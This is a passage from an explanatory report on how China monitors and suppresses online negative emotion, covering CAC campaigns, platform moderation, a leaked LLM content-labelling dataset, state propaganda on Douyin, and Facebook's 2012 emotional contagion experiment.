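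If these systems worked, Beijing would have less need to tolerate public complaints. But grid workers report to local authorities, who have reasons to hide bad news. A grid worker might report that a factory's former employees are angry, but would need more courage to report that a county leader had pocketed their compensation.

### What officials do with a warning

Officials can respond to a warning by resolving the grievance behind it. One of the posts that CASM misclassified as a protest came from a local government in Feidong, in eastern China, which said it had worked for seven days to help eight migrant workers recover 40,000 yuan in unpaid wages. To resolve such a dispute, an official needs to know who owes what to whom, and an emotion label adds little. False alarms also do little harm, since the worst outcome is usually a wasted inquiry.

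Police need to know when and where a protest will happen. In 2013, the government of Chengdu, a large city in southwestern China, saw Weibo posts calling for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. It made that Saturday and Sunday working days and ordered students to attend school. Only a few hundred people protested, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. The measures probably kept many people away, though the two cities may have differed in other ways. They also took the weekend away from residents who had no plans to protest.

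Muthiah and colleagues defend forecasting by arguing that a government with enough notice can address a grievance, and protesters may then cancel. They accept that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse such forecasts, and call for transparent, accountable institutions as a safeguard. They also suggest that better information about public feeling could encourage a dictatorship to negotiate a transition to democracy, but the Chengdu government had good information and used it to keep people off the streets.

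A false alarm does the most harm when it leads to detention, because an innocent person can lose their freedom. Benson and Goldstein warn that predictive surveillance lets a state act on what it believes someone will do instead of what they have done. Detention also makes mistakes hard to discover. If police detain a laid-off worker on Friday and she does not protest on Saturday, they can say that the warning was right and the detention worked, but she would also have been absent if she had never planned to go.

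## China's campaigns against negative emotions online

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, limits how much public anger people see partly through "clean and bright" campaigns, which give platforms a list of problems to clear up within a set period. The first, in 2016, mainly targeted illegal material such as child pornography and fraud, according to *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Wang, 2025). Since 2020 the CAC has run several campaigns a year, and their targets have widened to include moods.

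### How pessimism became a target

In December 2023 the CAC began a month-long campaign on short-video platforms such as Douyin. *'Deviant' content targeted on video platforms* (Yang, 2023), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, describes three targets: false information, including staged emergencies that spread panic; harmful behaviour, such as self-harm and dangerous stunts; and "erroneous concepts", such as ethnic hatred and hostility between men and women. The South China Morning Post's *China's online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and 'pessimism'* reported that the regulator's list of incorrect values included pessimism for the first time.

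On 22 September 2025 the CAC announced a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions". It covered social media, short videos and livestreams, along with their trending lists, recommendations and comments. The table is based on *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, an article by Newsgd, a state media outlet in Guangdong province.

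| Category | Examples of what the CAC banned |
|---|---|
| Group antagonism | Stigmatising people by region or gender; organised abuse by fans; teaching or selling ways to expose people's personal details |
| Fear and anxiety | Invented disasters; forged government notices; "insider" rumours about the economy; fake experts who sell courses |
| Online violence and hostility | Unedited footage of bloody scenes; animal abuse; AI images that glamorise violence |
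| Excessive pessimism | Claims that "hard work is useless" or "education is useless"; exaggerating isolated bad cases; memes of extreme self-mockery |

Many of the examples in the first three categories have identifiable victims. The fourth category is mainly about outlook, and applying it requires someone to decide how much pessimism is excessive.

State television's guidance also widened the first category. According to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, the broadcaster's commentary counted "all men are alike", written under a post about a domestic conflict, as inciting extreme group antagonism. The broadcaster also objected to mockery of "bizarre bosses".

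### Punishments, results and successors

The CAC told local regulators to penalise platforms, accounts and influencers' agencies for serious violations. Global Voices reports that four influencers, each with tens of millions of followers, lost their accounts within a week. One was Hu Chenfeng, who made videos about the cost of living and had divided consumers into "Apple people" and poorer "Android people". Index on Censorship reports that he first got into trouble over a 2023 video of a 78-year-old grandmother.

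Another was Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser who told students to choose degrees that lead to jobs. Wang says Zhang lost all his accounts, but the BBC's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* cites local reports that platforms had only stopped him from gaining followers. His accounts were working normally again on 22 October. Wang reports that in his first livestream afterwards, Zhang said every university major "has great potential".

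It is hard to tell which punishments resulted from the campaign. According to the BBC, Hu's posts were removed in the week before the campaign began. Weeks earlier, platforms had removed several bloggers who promoted "lying flat", or opting out of the competition for jobs and status. The CAC had already announced penalties against the apps Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo, partly for sensational posts about celebrities. Officials gave no public reasons for acting against Hu or Zhang.

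The CAC does not appear to have published results for the 2025 campaign alone. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), reports in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, that more than 60 campaigns from 2021 to 2025 removed 828 million items and led to action against 170 million accounts. The South China Morning Post had earlier reported, citing the CAC, that the campaigns suspended 1.35 billion accounts in 2021 and 2022 alone, so the two account totals can't measure the same thing. Neither total shows whether the campaigns made people less pessimistic.

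The effort continued after the two months ended. People's Daily reported that on 28 November 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, to create lasting mechanisms for governing the internet and to foster a rational and positive mindset online. A four-month campaign to protect minors followed in July 2026. Its targets include staged videos about truancy and "lying flat" at school, according to Science and Technology Daily.

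The closest successor, a two-month campaign that began in September 2026, targeted fake personas in short videos, including people who pretend to be struggling delivery riders to win sympathy. According to the notice published by Xinhua, it also covered invented stories of domestic violence or kidnapping that stir up "panic" and "anger". Platforms could not excuse such videos by labelling them as fiction, and had to keep them out of recommendations. Enforcing this requires knowing whether a story is true, because a real rider who takes her child on deliveries may look just as exhausted as an actress playing one.

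### How a platform carries out an order

The CAC leaves most of the daily work to platforms. Ryan and colleagues identify six methods. In a hypothetical case, a delivery rider films himself after midnight, says that hard work is useless because fines took half his pay, and uploads the clip.

The first check on a video is a keyword filter, which transcribes the speech, reads any on-screen text and compares both with a list of banned phrases. If the list includes "hard work is useless", the filter can block a video containing that phrase or send it to a reviewer. It would also catch a teacher who quotes the phrase to disagree with it, and miss a delivery rider who makes the same complaint in other words.

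Automated moderation systems then examine the pictures, sound and text. Baidu's system, for example, estimates the probability that a clip breaks a rule and uses thresholds to decide whether to block it, limit its spread or queue it for review. Baidu advertises four main categories: pornography, prohibited content, abusive advertising and "nausea/discomfort". The last comes close to classifying the emotion a video evokes, but judging by its name, it covers disgusting images rather than gloomy opinions.

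If the clip passes, the recommender can still show it to very few people. Compliance staff watch dashboards and might add new phrases to the filter if complaints from riders suddenly increase. The platform can also restrict the rider's account. Tencent's moderation system gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeated violations.

Human reviewers decide borderline cases. Ryan and colleagues found that employers advertised for reviewers with "political acumen" and most often offered salaries of 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about US$420 to US$840). Reviewers also tell engineers which posts the software missed or wrongly flagged, and the engineers use this feedback to improve the software.

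Vague rules affect where a platform sets its thresholds. Suppose that wrongly deleting a video costs it V in lost viewing, while leaving up a banned one costs it F in expected penalties. If p is the probability that the video is banned, deletion is cheaper when:

p · F > (1 − p) · V, which means p > V / (V + F)

If F is 19 times V, the platform's best choice is to delete any video with more than a 5% chance of being banned. About 19 in 20 of the videos just above that threshold would break no rule. A vague order makes this worse because the platform can't be confident that many ordinary complaints are allowed. The model is simplified, but it supports Wang's argument that unclear criteria lead platforms to restrict or delete posts indiscriminately.

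Platforms could have enforced much of the notice with lists of phrases, topics and accounts, without software that recognises pessimism. Ryan and colleagues document that compliance teams track sentiment on dashboards, and a 2026 textbook from Tsinghua University Press teaches sentiment analysis as a method of public opinion monitoring. Evidence that platforms use it to delete posts is weaker. In his essay *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law says that platforms use sentiment analysis in systems that can remove posts automatically, but he does not identify a particular system. It is therefore an inference that platforms deleted videos in 2025 because a classifier had labelled them sad or hopeless.

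In his article, Zhuang calls on platforms and regulators to make more use of automation to prevent and control inflammatory behaviour online. He wants better "intelligent recognition" but does not say whether this would include recognising emotions.

### The dataset leaked in 2025

Files leaked in March 2025 gave a rare view of a language model sorting sensitive content. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found them in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. They took up 300 gigabytes and contained 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025).

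According to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), each item came with the same instructions, which told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the item into one of 38 categories. The model returned its answer in a format that other software could read. The highest-priority categories were military matters, current affairs and "social developments", which covered social problems, disputes over livelihoods and emergencies.

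The categories China Media Project describes are based on topic rather than emotion. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* lists labour disputes among the priority topics, so a transcript of the delivery rider's complaint about fines would probably qualify however calmly he spoke. The leaked data included a business owner's complaint about corrupt police and a lament for villages where only children and old people remain. The model was also instructed to flag political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders.

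It is less clear what happened to an item after the model flagged it. TechCrunch describes the system as built mainly for censorship, and Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. But according to the instructions, the results are for public opinion monitoring services. The same instructions would also suit a vendor that sends clients a daily list of troubling stories. Some of the articles have since disappeared from the web, but that doesn't show the model caused their removal.

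The builder is also unknown. China Media Project says the files strongly suggest that Baidu is automating its content review, but acknowledges that it could not confirm Baidu as the source. TechCrunch is rightly more cautious, because many kinds of organisations rent space on Baidu's servers. The newest entries date from December 2024, nine months before the campaign against negative emotions, so the leak can't show how platforms carried it out.

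### Criticism survived, calls to gather did not

The best-known research on Chinese censorship suggests that negative emotion was not the main reason censors deleted posts in the early 2010s. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. They downloaded the posts soon after publication, before censors had removed most of the banned ones, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts.

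The researchers looked for sudden increases in posting and identified the event behind each one. Deletions rose sharply when the event had "collective action potential", meaning that it involved offline protests or crowds, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling that had previously led to protests. Censors deleted posts about these events whether they supported or criticised the government. Harsh criticism of officials and policies often survived if it was unconnected to such an event. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, and censors deleted them at high rates.

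A study of this kind can't detect posts that a filter blocks before publication. Supportive and critical posts may also differ in other ways. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) addressed both problems with an experiment in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts, randomly varying whether these supported or criticised the government. Posts about events with collective action potential were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other events. Whether a post supported the government made no clear difference. The team also set up its own social media site, obtained moderation software from a Chinese company, and saw how many options the software gave a site's managers.

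On paper, the 2025 campaign departs from this pattern. A person who says that hard work is useless isn't asking anyone to gather, and someone who is "lying flat" has withdrawn from public life rather than organised against the government. The campaign also covered opinions about marriage and work that don't mention the state.

But King, Pan and Roberts measured what platforms removed, whereas the notice describes only what the CAC wanted them to remove. Most pessimistic posts may have stayed online in 2025. The influencers who lost their accounts are also unusual. With tens of millions of followers, they could have spread a call to protest even if they had never made one, and officials may have feared that more than their pessimism.

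Repeating the 2014 experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could submit otherwise similar videos to Douyin, randomly making some hopeful and others pessimistic, and vary whether the videos mention a protest. They would also have to measure how many people saw each video, since a recommender can hide a post without deleting it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the negative-emotion campaigns.

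### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship software is trained on examples of posts to censor, but censorship makes such posts scarcer, which Law calls the "authoritarian data problem". The chilling effect reduces the number of critical posts, and people who still write them disguise their criticism with puns, homophones and historical references. A classifier trained on the remaining posts, few of which express open dissent, may not recognise new disguises.

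Protesters in China exploited an extreme version of this gap when they opposed COVID-19 restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. An image classifier could later be trained to recognise the sheets, but only after someone had decided what they meant.

To offset the bias in domestic data, censors could train their models on posts from platforms outside China, where people criticise the government more freely. This helps the models detect open criticism but is less useful for coded language, because people on X have less need to disguise their criticism than people on Weibo. According to Law, simulations found that foreign data did not make up for the bias. He advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give censors more examples of coded language.

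Human reviewers are a better remedy, since they can recognise a new joke and add it to a filter. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke about "immortality" never reached the colleague he sent it to. A simple filter is enough once someone knows which word to block. But a joke can spread before reviewers block it, and they may fall behind during a crisis.

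Newer language models probably reduce the problem further. An older classifier might need thousands of labelled examples of satire, whereas the leaked instructions just described it. One item in the dataset used the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to make a point about fleeting power. A model trained on a lot of ordinary Chinese will recognise the idiom, even if its training data included few attacks on Xi. It may still miss a reference to that day's news, though staff can add a sentence to its instructions without retraining it. The published accounts of the leak contain no accuracy figures, so they don't show how often the model detected such hints.

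Pessimism is hard for a model to classify for a different reason. Examples are plentiful, but the boundary between ordinary and "excessive" pessimism is unclear, and collecting more data would not show where the CAC wants it.

### Protection from harm or suppression of grievances

The official case for these campaigns is strongest when they target fraud, harassment or panic. In June 2023 police in Huazhou, Guangdong, detained ten people, all under 22, who had used a livestream to advertise a fight over a girlfriend. Yang reports that the fight was scripted to attract viewers. Global Voices describes organised groups that teach teenagers how to expose strangers' personal details and harass them. A forged disaster warning can make people flee needlessly. The CAC cites the welfare of minors and elderly people, and some of its targets plainly endanger both.

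Critics object that the same orders suppress legitimate complaints. Youth unemployment was 18.9% in August 2025, the month before the campaign. Simon Luo, a social scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the BBC that preventing young people from venting might worsen their mental state. This is plausible, but the campaign provides no evidence either way. China Media Project criticises the reliance on temporary campaigns instead of consistent rules, since platforms that fear punishment will delete more to be safe.

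Two real cases test these arguments. In the first, a couple in Henan province posted videos in 2023 about a flat they had made a down payment on before the developer stopped building. They grew more desperate and said the developer had assaulted them when they asked for a refund. Most of their accounts were suspended in late November, shortly before the CAC announced its campaign against pessimism.

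The videos could well have alarmed other buyers. That alarm was useful if the story was true, because it warned people who might otherwise have lost their savings, whereas removing an invented story would have protected the public and the developer. Officials could have checked the story by inspecting the building site and the contract, but not by analysing the couple's distress. The South China Morning Post mentions no finding that the couple had lied. On that evidence, the critics have the better argument. The case is less clearly a departure from what King, Pan and Roberts found, since buyers in an unfinished block share a grievance and could easily organise a protest.

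The other case is a blogger called "Xiao A is online", whom platforms removed a few weeks before the 2025 campaign. He travelled around China, stayed in hostels for 400 yuan a month (about US$55) and ate one cheap takeaway meal a day. Global Voices reports that he often looked cheerful and, according to fans, refused donations. Software that scored his face or tone of voice might have labelled his videos positive, even though his way of life fitted what the CAC called excessive pessimism.

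Some teenagers might have copied him and given up on school, so the official concern for minors has some merit. But he does not appear to have harassed anyone or spread false alarms, and an adult can reasonably choose to live cheaply. Chinese platforms already have a restricted mode for minors, so they could have kept his videos out of it and left them available to adults.

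## State accounts and "positive energy" on Douyin

Chinese officials also steer opinion by publishing and promoting content. The Party calls the shaping of public discussion "public opinion guidance", a term that covers both censorship and propaganda. On Douyin, police forces, fire brigades and state broadcasters upload thousands of videos a day, and national rules direct platforms to favour uplifting content. Researchers know far more about the number of these videos than about their effect on viewers.

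### Five million videos in a year

For *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 21,208 Douyin accounts with ties to the government or the Party and collected everything the accounts posted between June 2020 and June 2021. After dropping accounts that posted nothing or had unclear ties, they had 5.14 million videos from 18,684 accounts, or about 275 per account. They read each account's verification details to find out which organisation ran it and at what level of government.

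Police and other security bodies ran 6,099 of the accounts, more than state media (4,510) or propaganda departments (2,144). County-level bodies ran 9,509 accounts and central bodies ran 544. The count excludes influencers and contractors who work for the state without disclosing it.

To test whether local accounts merely copied central ones, Lu and colleagues used ViSiL, a neural network that compares two videos frame by frame, accounts for the order of the frames, and scores each pair from 0 to 1. After checking examples by hand, they set the threshold for a match at 0.75. They compared about 9.7 million pairs for each of 244 days. On average, only about 10% of local videos matched a central one. The share peaked on 22 May 2021, when the rice scientist Yuan Longping died, but was still less than half.

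Central accounts also reposted local videos. About 31% of central videos had a local match, and in 55% of those cases a local account had posted first. Lu and colleagues call this bottom-up flow "the predominant pattern", but that is true only of videos that appeared at both levels. About 17% of all central videos had an earlier local version. In some of these cases, both accounts may have taken the footage from an ordinary user.

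Five coders then sorted a random sample of 18,571 videos by theme, with 74% agreement. Lu and colleagues classed nearly 49% of the state accounts' content as propaganda, much of it in a category they call "moral society", which covers good deeds by ordinary people and public servants. In one video, a nine-year-old girl carries a lost toddler to the police. In another, a health worker who stayed at her post bows towards the town where her mother has died. The footage is often poor, and much of the emotion comes from captions and stirring music. Local accounts mostly posted videos like these and practical announcements, such as notices of power cuts, while central accounts posted more nationalism and Party ideology.

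It is debatable whether a video of a kind child is propaganda. Lu and colleagues count such a video as propaganda because it seems to credit the regime with producing a good society, but a county police officer might have posted it simply because the story was touching. In an earlier study of trending Douyin videos, researchers found that most videos from state accounts had nothing to do with government or politics.

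Entertainment and sensational content made up 25% of the state accounts' videos, compared with 86% of trending videos from other accounts, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The data on other accounts cover only 17 days in June 2020.

### Counting likes instead of reading emotions

Officials can tell from likes which videos move people, without using an emotion classifier. In a hypothetical example, a county fire brigade posts three clips in a week. A safety inspection gets 60 likes, a training drill 400 and a flood rescue 90,000. An editor at a national account sees the figures and reposts the rescue, without needing to know whether viewers felt fear, admiration or relief. The brigade learns to film more rescues, and its superiors can use the figures to compare it with other brigades.

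The engagement data fit this explanation. On central accounts, videos that had first appeared on local accounts received more likes, comments and shares than the central accounts' own productions. They also contained more propaganda, so central accounts were not just borrowing entertainment. SCCEI presents this as evidence that local videos get more engagement than central ones, but the comparison includes only local videos that central accounts reposted. Editors presumably picked clips that were already doing well, so the result is weak evidence about the average county video.

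The number of likes also depends on who posts. People's Daily has about 155 million followers on Douyin, and 30% of the videos it posted between 2018 and mid-2023 received more than 2 million likes. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, posted about 27,000 videos, and 19 of them passed 2 million likes. Dividing likes by views gives a fairer comparison. A clip with 10,000 likes from 100,000 views (10%) probably appealed more to the people who saw it than one with 200,000 likes from 10 million views (2%), although the recommender may have shown the less-viewed clip mainly to people who already liked similar videos.

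A classifier could add speed by scoring a clip before anyone had watched it, and some explanation by sorting thousands of comments into admiration and mockery. One research team ran sentiment analysis on comments under 500 widely viewed videos from 50 police accounts, and found more positive comments under humorous videos than under traditional propaganda. But AV-CANet, the model trained on eMotions, missed almost half of the sad clips in its test, so a propagandist choosing between two drafts might learn more by posting both and comparing their likes.

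### Emotions in the most popular videos

Another team studied the emotions in state media videos. They collected every video with more than 2 million likes from four news accounts between March 2018 and July 2023. People's Daily and the state broadcaster's CCTV News represented central media, and The Paper and Sichuan Observation represented local media. Coders sorted the videos by hand into four groups.

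| Emotion group | Central (2,598 videos) | Local (254 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, disgust, fear, intolerance | 39.7% | 10.6% |
| Anticipation, acceptance, respect | 30.9% | 58.0% |
| Joy, calm, pleasantness | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Surprise, shock, confusion | 8.2% | 3.9% |

State media evidently don't avoid anger. The first group accounted for 68% of the videos about international diplomacy, many of which criticised foreign governments. The CAC's campaigns against negative emotions therefore seem to depend partly on the target of the anger. Videos about soldiers, police and firefighters mostly fell into the group that includes respect.

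This study did not measure effects on viewers, since coders assigned the emotions. It also can't show that anger or respect made a video popular, because it included no unpopular videos for comparison. Sichuan Observation produced 235 of the 254 local videos, so the local figures mostly describe one outlet.

### Positive energy in the app and in the law

Douyin was promoting "positive energy" years before the government issued rules on recommendation algorithms. By June 2018, more than 500 government accounts had posted videos on this theme, which together had over 1.6 billion views. Douyin gave such videos their own trending section, called Positive Energy. Researchers who analysed more than 800 videos from the section describe them as "playful patriotism".

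The company had commercial reasons to cooperate, because the government had permanently closed several digital platforms for spreading "vulgarity", which it treats as the opposite of positive energy. Zifeng Chen, who studied the rival app Kuaishou at the LSE, argues that the state uses companies' pursuit of profit to make them govern themselves.

Official guidance, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (translated by DigiChina), then made positive energy "the general requirement" for governing algorithms. Binding rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, also translated by DigiChina), took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 requires them to present content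 that fits mainstream values in the most visible places, including front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows. It also requires mechanisms for "manual intervention", so staff must be able to override the algorithm.

Article 14 forbids platforms from using algorithms to manipulate topic lists, control hot searches or influence public opinion. This appears to conflict with Article 11, but the rules probably mean that platforms may not manipulate these lists for themselves or paying clients, and must still use them to promote officially approved values. Article 17 lets users switch off personalised recommendations.

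A platform that breaches Article 14 and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. For breaches of Articles 6 and 11, the rules refer regulators to other laws. The rules don't define positive energy or say how much of it a feed must contain, so compliance is hard to measure. Platforms that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, so regulators should know more than outsiders do. Nobody appears to have published figures on how Douyin's feed changed after the rules took effect, and Lu and colleagues' data end nine months before that date.

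### Fabricated posts that change the subject

Verified Douyin accounts show which organisation runs them, but other government posts are written to look as if they come from ordinary people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) studied such posts using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 text posts from 2013 and 2014. Government agencies contributed 99.3% of them, and there was no sign that the writers were paid extra.

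King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts by these commenters and found none that argued with the government's critics, contrary to what journalists and academics had generally assumed. They used software to estimate that about 80% of posts in the whole archive were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

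The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district office emailed at 5:30 p.m. to point out popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of fabricated posts about other subjects, including local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that could lead to protests, which fits their earlier findings about what censors delete. Other bursts coincided with holidays and political meetings, when they argue protests are more likely, but those posts might also have been routine celebration.

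Their estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year for the whole country takes three steps:

1. The archive contained 30,215 posts from one year. It included 202 of the 1,031 accounts in the district that seemed to exist only for this work, so King and colleagues scaled the posts up to 154,216.
2. That was 0.531 posts per internet user in the district. Applying this rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts.
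3. They divided the Jiangxi total by the province's internet users, which gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplied by China's 617.58 million users.

The rate should have stayed the same between the second and third steps. It rose because the second step implies that Jiangxi had about 20 million internet users, while the third uses 14.68 million. Using the same figure in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. Both totals depend heavily on the assumption that other places resemble one district.

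King and colleagues tested part of that assumption by sending private messages to suspected government commenters across China, asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of ordinary users. The similar rates among suspected and known commenters support the method used to identify government accounts, but not the exact total. The researchers could not measure how well the posts distracted readers. Their evidence also predates generative AI, which companies such as GoLaxy have since used to write propaganda.

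### Do the videos change what people feel or believe?

Lu and colleagues counted uploads, but few people may have seen many of the videos. A like shows that someone saw a video and responded to it, but not that it persuaded them. For example, a viewer can like a video because they admire the firefighter in it, without thinking any better of the county government.

Many viewers seem to enjoy state accounts' videos on Douyin, judging by the comments under humorous police clips. The Wilson Center's *New Propaganda* argues that such videos persuade better than traditional propaganda, though their power has limits. Friendly comments are weak evidence that the videos persuade, because people who dislike the police may not watch them or may watch without commenting.

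Experiments provide better evidence of how propaganda videos affect viewers. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Mattingly and Yao took widely viewed nationalist videos about foreign violations of China's sovereignty and showed them to people in China. The videos changed viewers' emotions and increased anti-foreign sentiment, and the change in attitudes was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more willing to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. In *The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (2020), Pan, Shao and Xu tested videos that imitated state television news. These videos moved viewers' opinions towards the policies they promoted, and the effect lasted for up to 48 hours.

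The experiment closest to Douyin concerned a 2023 draft law that would let police detain people for up to ten days for clothing or speech "harming national sentiments". In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) randomly assigned 2,122 people to watch real Douyin clips for the law, against it, one of each, or none. Each side's message had calm and emotional versions. Participants could then write a comment, which the researchers submitted anonymously to the legislature's website during the public consultation.

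In a study by Fisman and colleagues, 11.4% of people who saw no video wrote a comment opposing the law. A nationalist clip lowered that share by 4.8 percentage points, and a critical clip raised it by 6.6. Watching one of each had no detectable effect. The emotional nationalist clip had a larger effect than the calm one, but among critical clips the calm one had the larger effect. Emotion may not explain either difference, because the study used only one clip of each type and the emotional nationalist speaker also disparaged the law's opponents.

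In a follow-up experiment, Fisman and colleagues showed 536 new participants either the calm or the emotional version of the nationalist clip, then told them that earlier participants did not, on average, see critics of the law as especially unpatriotic. The two versions no longer differed in effect. This suggests that the emotional version had silenced people partly by making them expect disapproval. They may still have disliked the law, so an agency that monitored only their comments could mistake their silence for agreement.

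The effect was undetectable six months later, and 82% of those who replied remembered little or nothing of the videos, although only 16% of the original participants took part in the follow-ups. The researchers had also edited the clips to hide who published them, and there is no direct evidence that the government made the videos. The experiment therefore tested the effect of popular political videos, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of state accounts.

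Other research casts doubt on whether lighter propaganda works. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, analysed seven million posts from 96 state media accounts and ran two large experiments. Mixing propaganda with entertainment did not increase engagement or strengthen emotional attachment to the government, and it put off viewers who wanted serious content. The Harvard-Yenching Institute's website lists the paper as removed in January 2026, which makes the result harder to check. If the result holds, videos that provoke anger at foreigners may persuade people more than jokes from the police do.

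Fisman and colleagues tested the effects of a single viewing of one or two clips, but the average Douyin user spends 73.6 minutes a day on the app and may see similar messages for years. Repetition could make the effects last longer or lead people to swipe past the clips.

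## Experiments that changed the emotional content of feeds

A platform can change what people see by moving some posts up the feed and others down. Researchers have tested how this affects people's moods since 2012, mostly on Facebook and X, where many posts are text. They have found small effects and little sign that these last.

### Facebook's 2012 experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University.

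Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each time someone in the first group loaded the feed, the software dropped each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. The dropped posts remained visible on the friends' own pages.

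Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost posts at random. Because 46.8% of posts contained positive words, a person who lost a tenth of those posts lost about 4.7% of the whole feed, and the matching control group lost the same share. Only 22.4% of posts contained negative words, so the other control group lost fewer posts.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the participants' own status updates, which totalled more than 3 million posts and 122 million words. The table shows how the share of such words changed compared with the control group, in percentage points, with the standardised effect in brackets.

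| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (about 0.01) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

The paper prints 0.001 for the effect in the top right cell, but its own test statistic implies about 0.01.

People also wrote less when their feeds contained less emotion. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were missing and 0.3% fewer when negative posts were missing. A platform that depends on people posting therefore has a commercial reason to keep emotional posts in the feed.

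### What an effect of 0.02 means

A standardised effect expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much people vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

For one person, an effect of 0.02 is negligible. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every 1,000, and the average participant wrote about 200 words that week. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen fewer positive posts would have the lower share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the experiment had had no effect.

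Among a billion users, the same effect could add roughly 2 million people to those who are distressed in a given week. Suppose that moods follow a bell curve and that 5% of users feel bad enough that week to count as distressed. If everyone's mood fell by 0.02 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 5.2%. Most of the additional people would already have been close to the threshold. This calculation also assumes that the effect on words equals the effect on mood, which Kramer and colleagues did not establish.

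An average can also hide large differences between people. If 2% of users fell by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average effect would still be 0.02 standard deviations. In either case it would be hard to show that the feed had harmed a particular person, which could matter for laws that require proof of significant harm, such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI.

### Consent, word counts and imitation

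Facebook did not ask participants for specific consent. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by agreeing to the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. But users who accept general terms aren't told that the company will try to change their emotions, and they can't decline to take part.

In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Cornell's ethics board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the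 paper.

Another objection is that counting words is a poor way to measure feelings. Kramer and colleagues replied that scores from the word list correlate with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. But word lists can fail badly, as they did with happiness in British tweets. Random assignment helps, because a list that counts "not happy" as positive will do so in both groups. However, random assignment can't show that a change in people's words reflects a change in how they felt, and nobody asked the participants about their feelings.

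People might also have been imitating their friends' language. Kramer and colleagues accept that imitation may have played a part, but argue that it can't explain why people used more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts. But imitation could explain this too, because removing negative posts from a feed raises the share of positive language available to copy. People might also hold back good news when their friends seem gloomy. The experiment shows that the emotional content of a feed affects what people write, but only suggests that it affects what they feel.

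### Reordering posts on X

A later experiment dealt with several of these problems. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The participants consented, and the researchers asked them directly how they felt. The details below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

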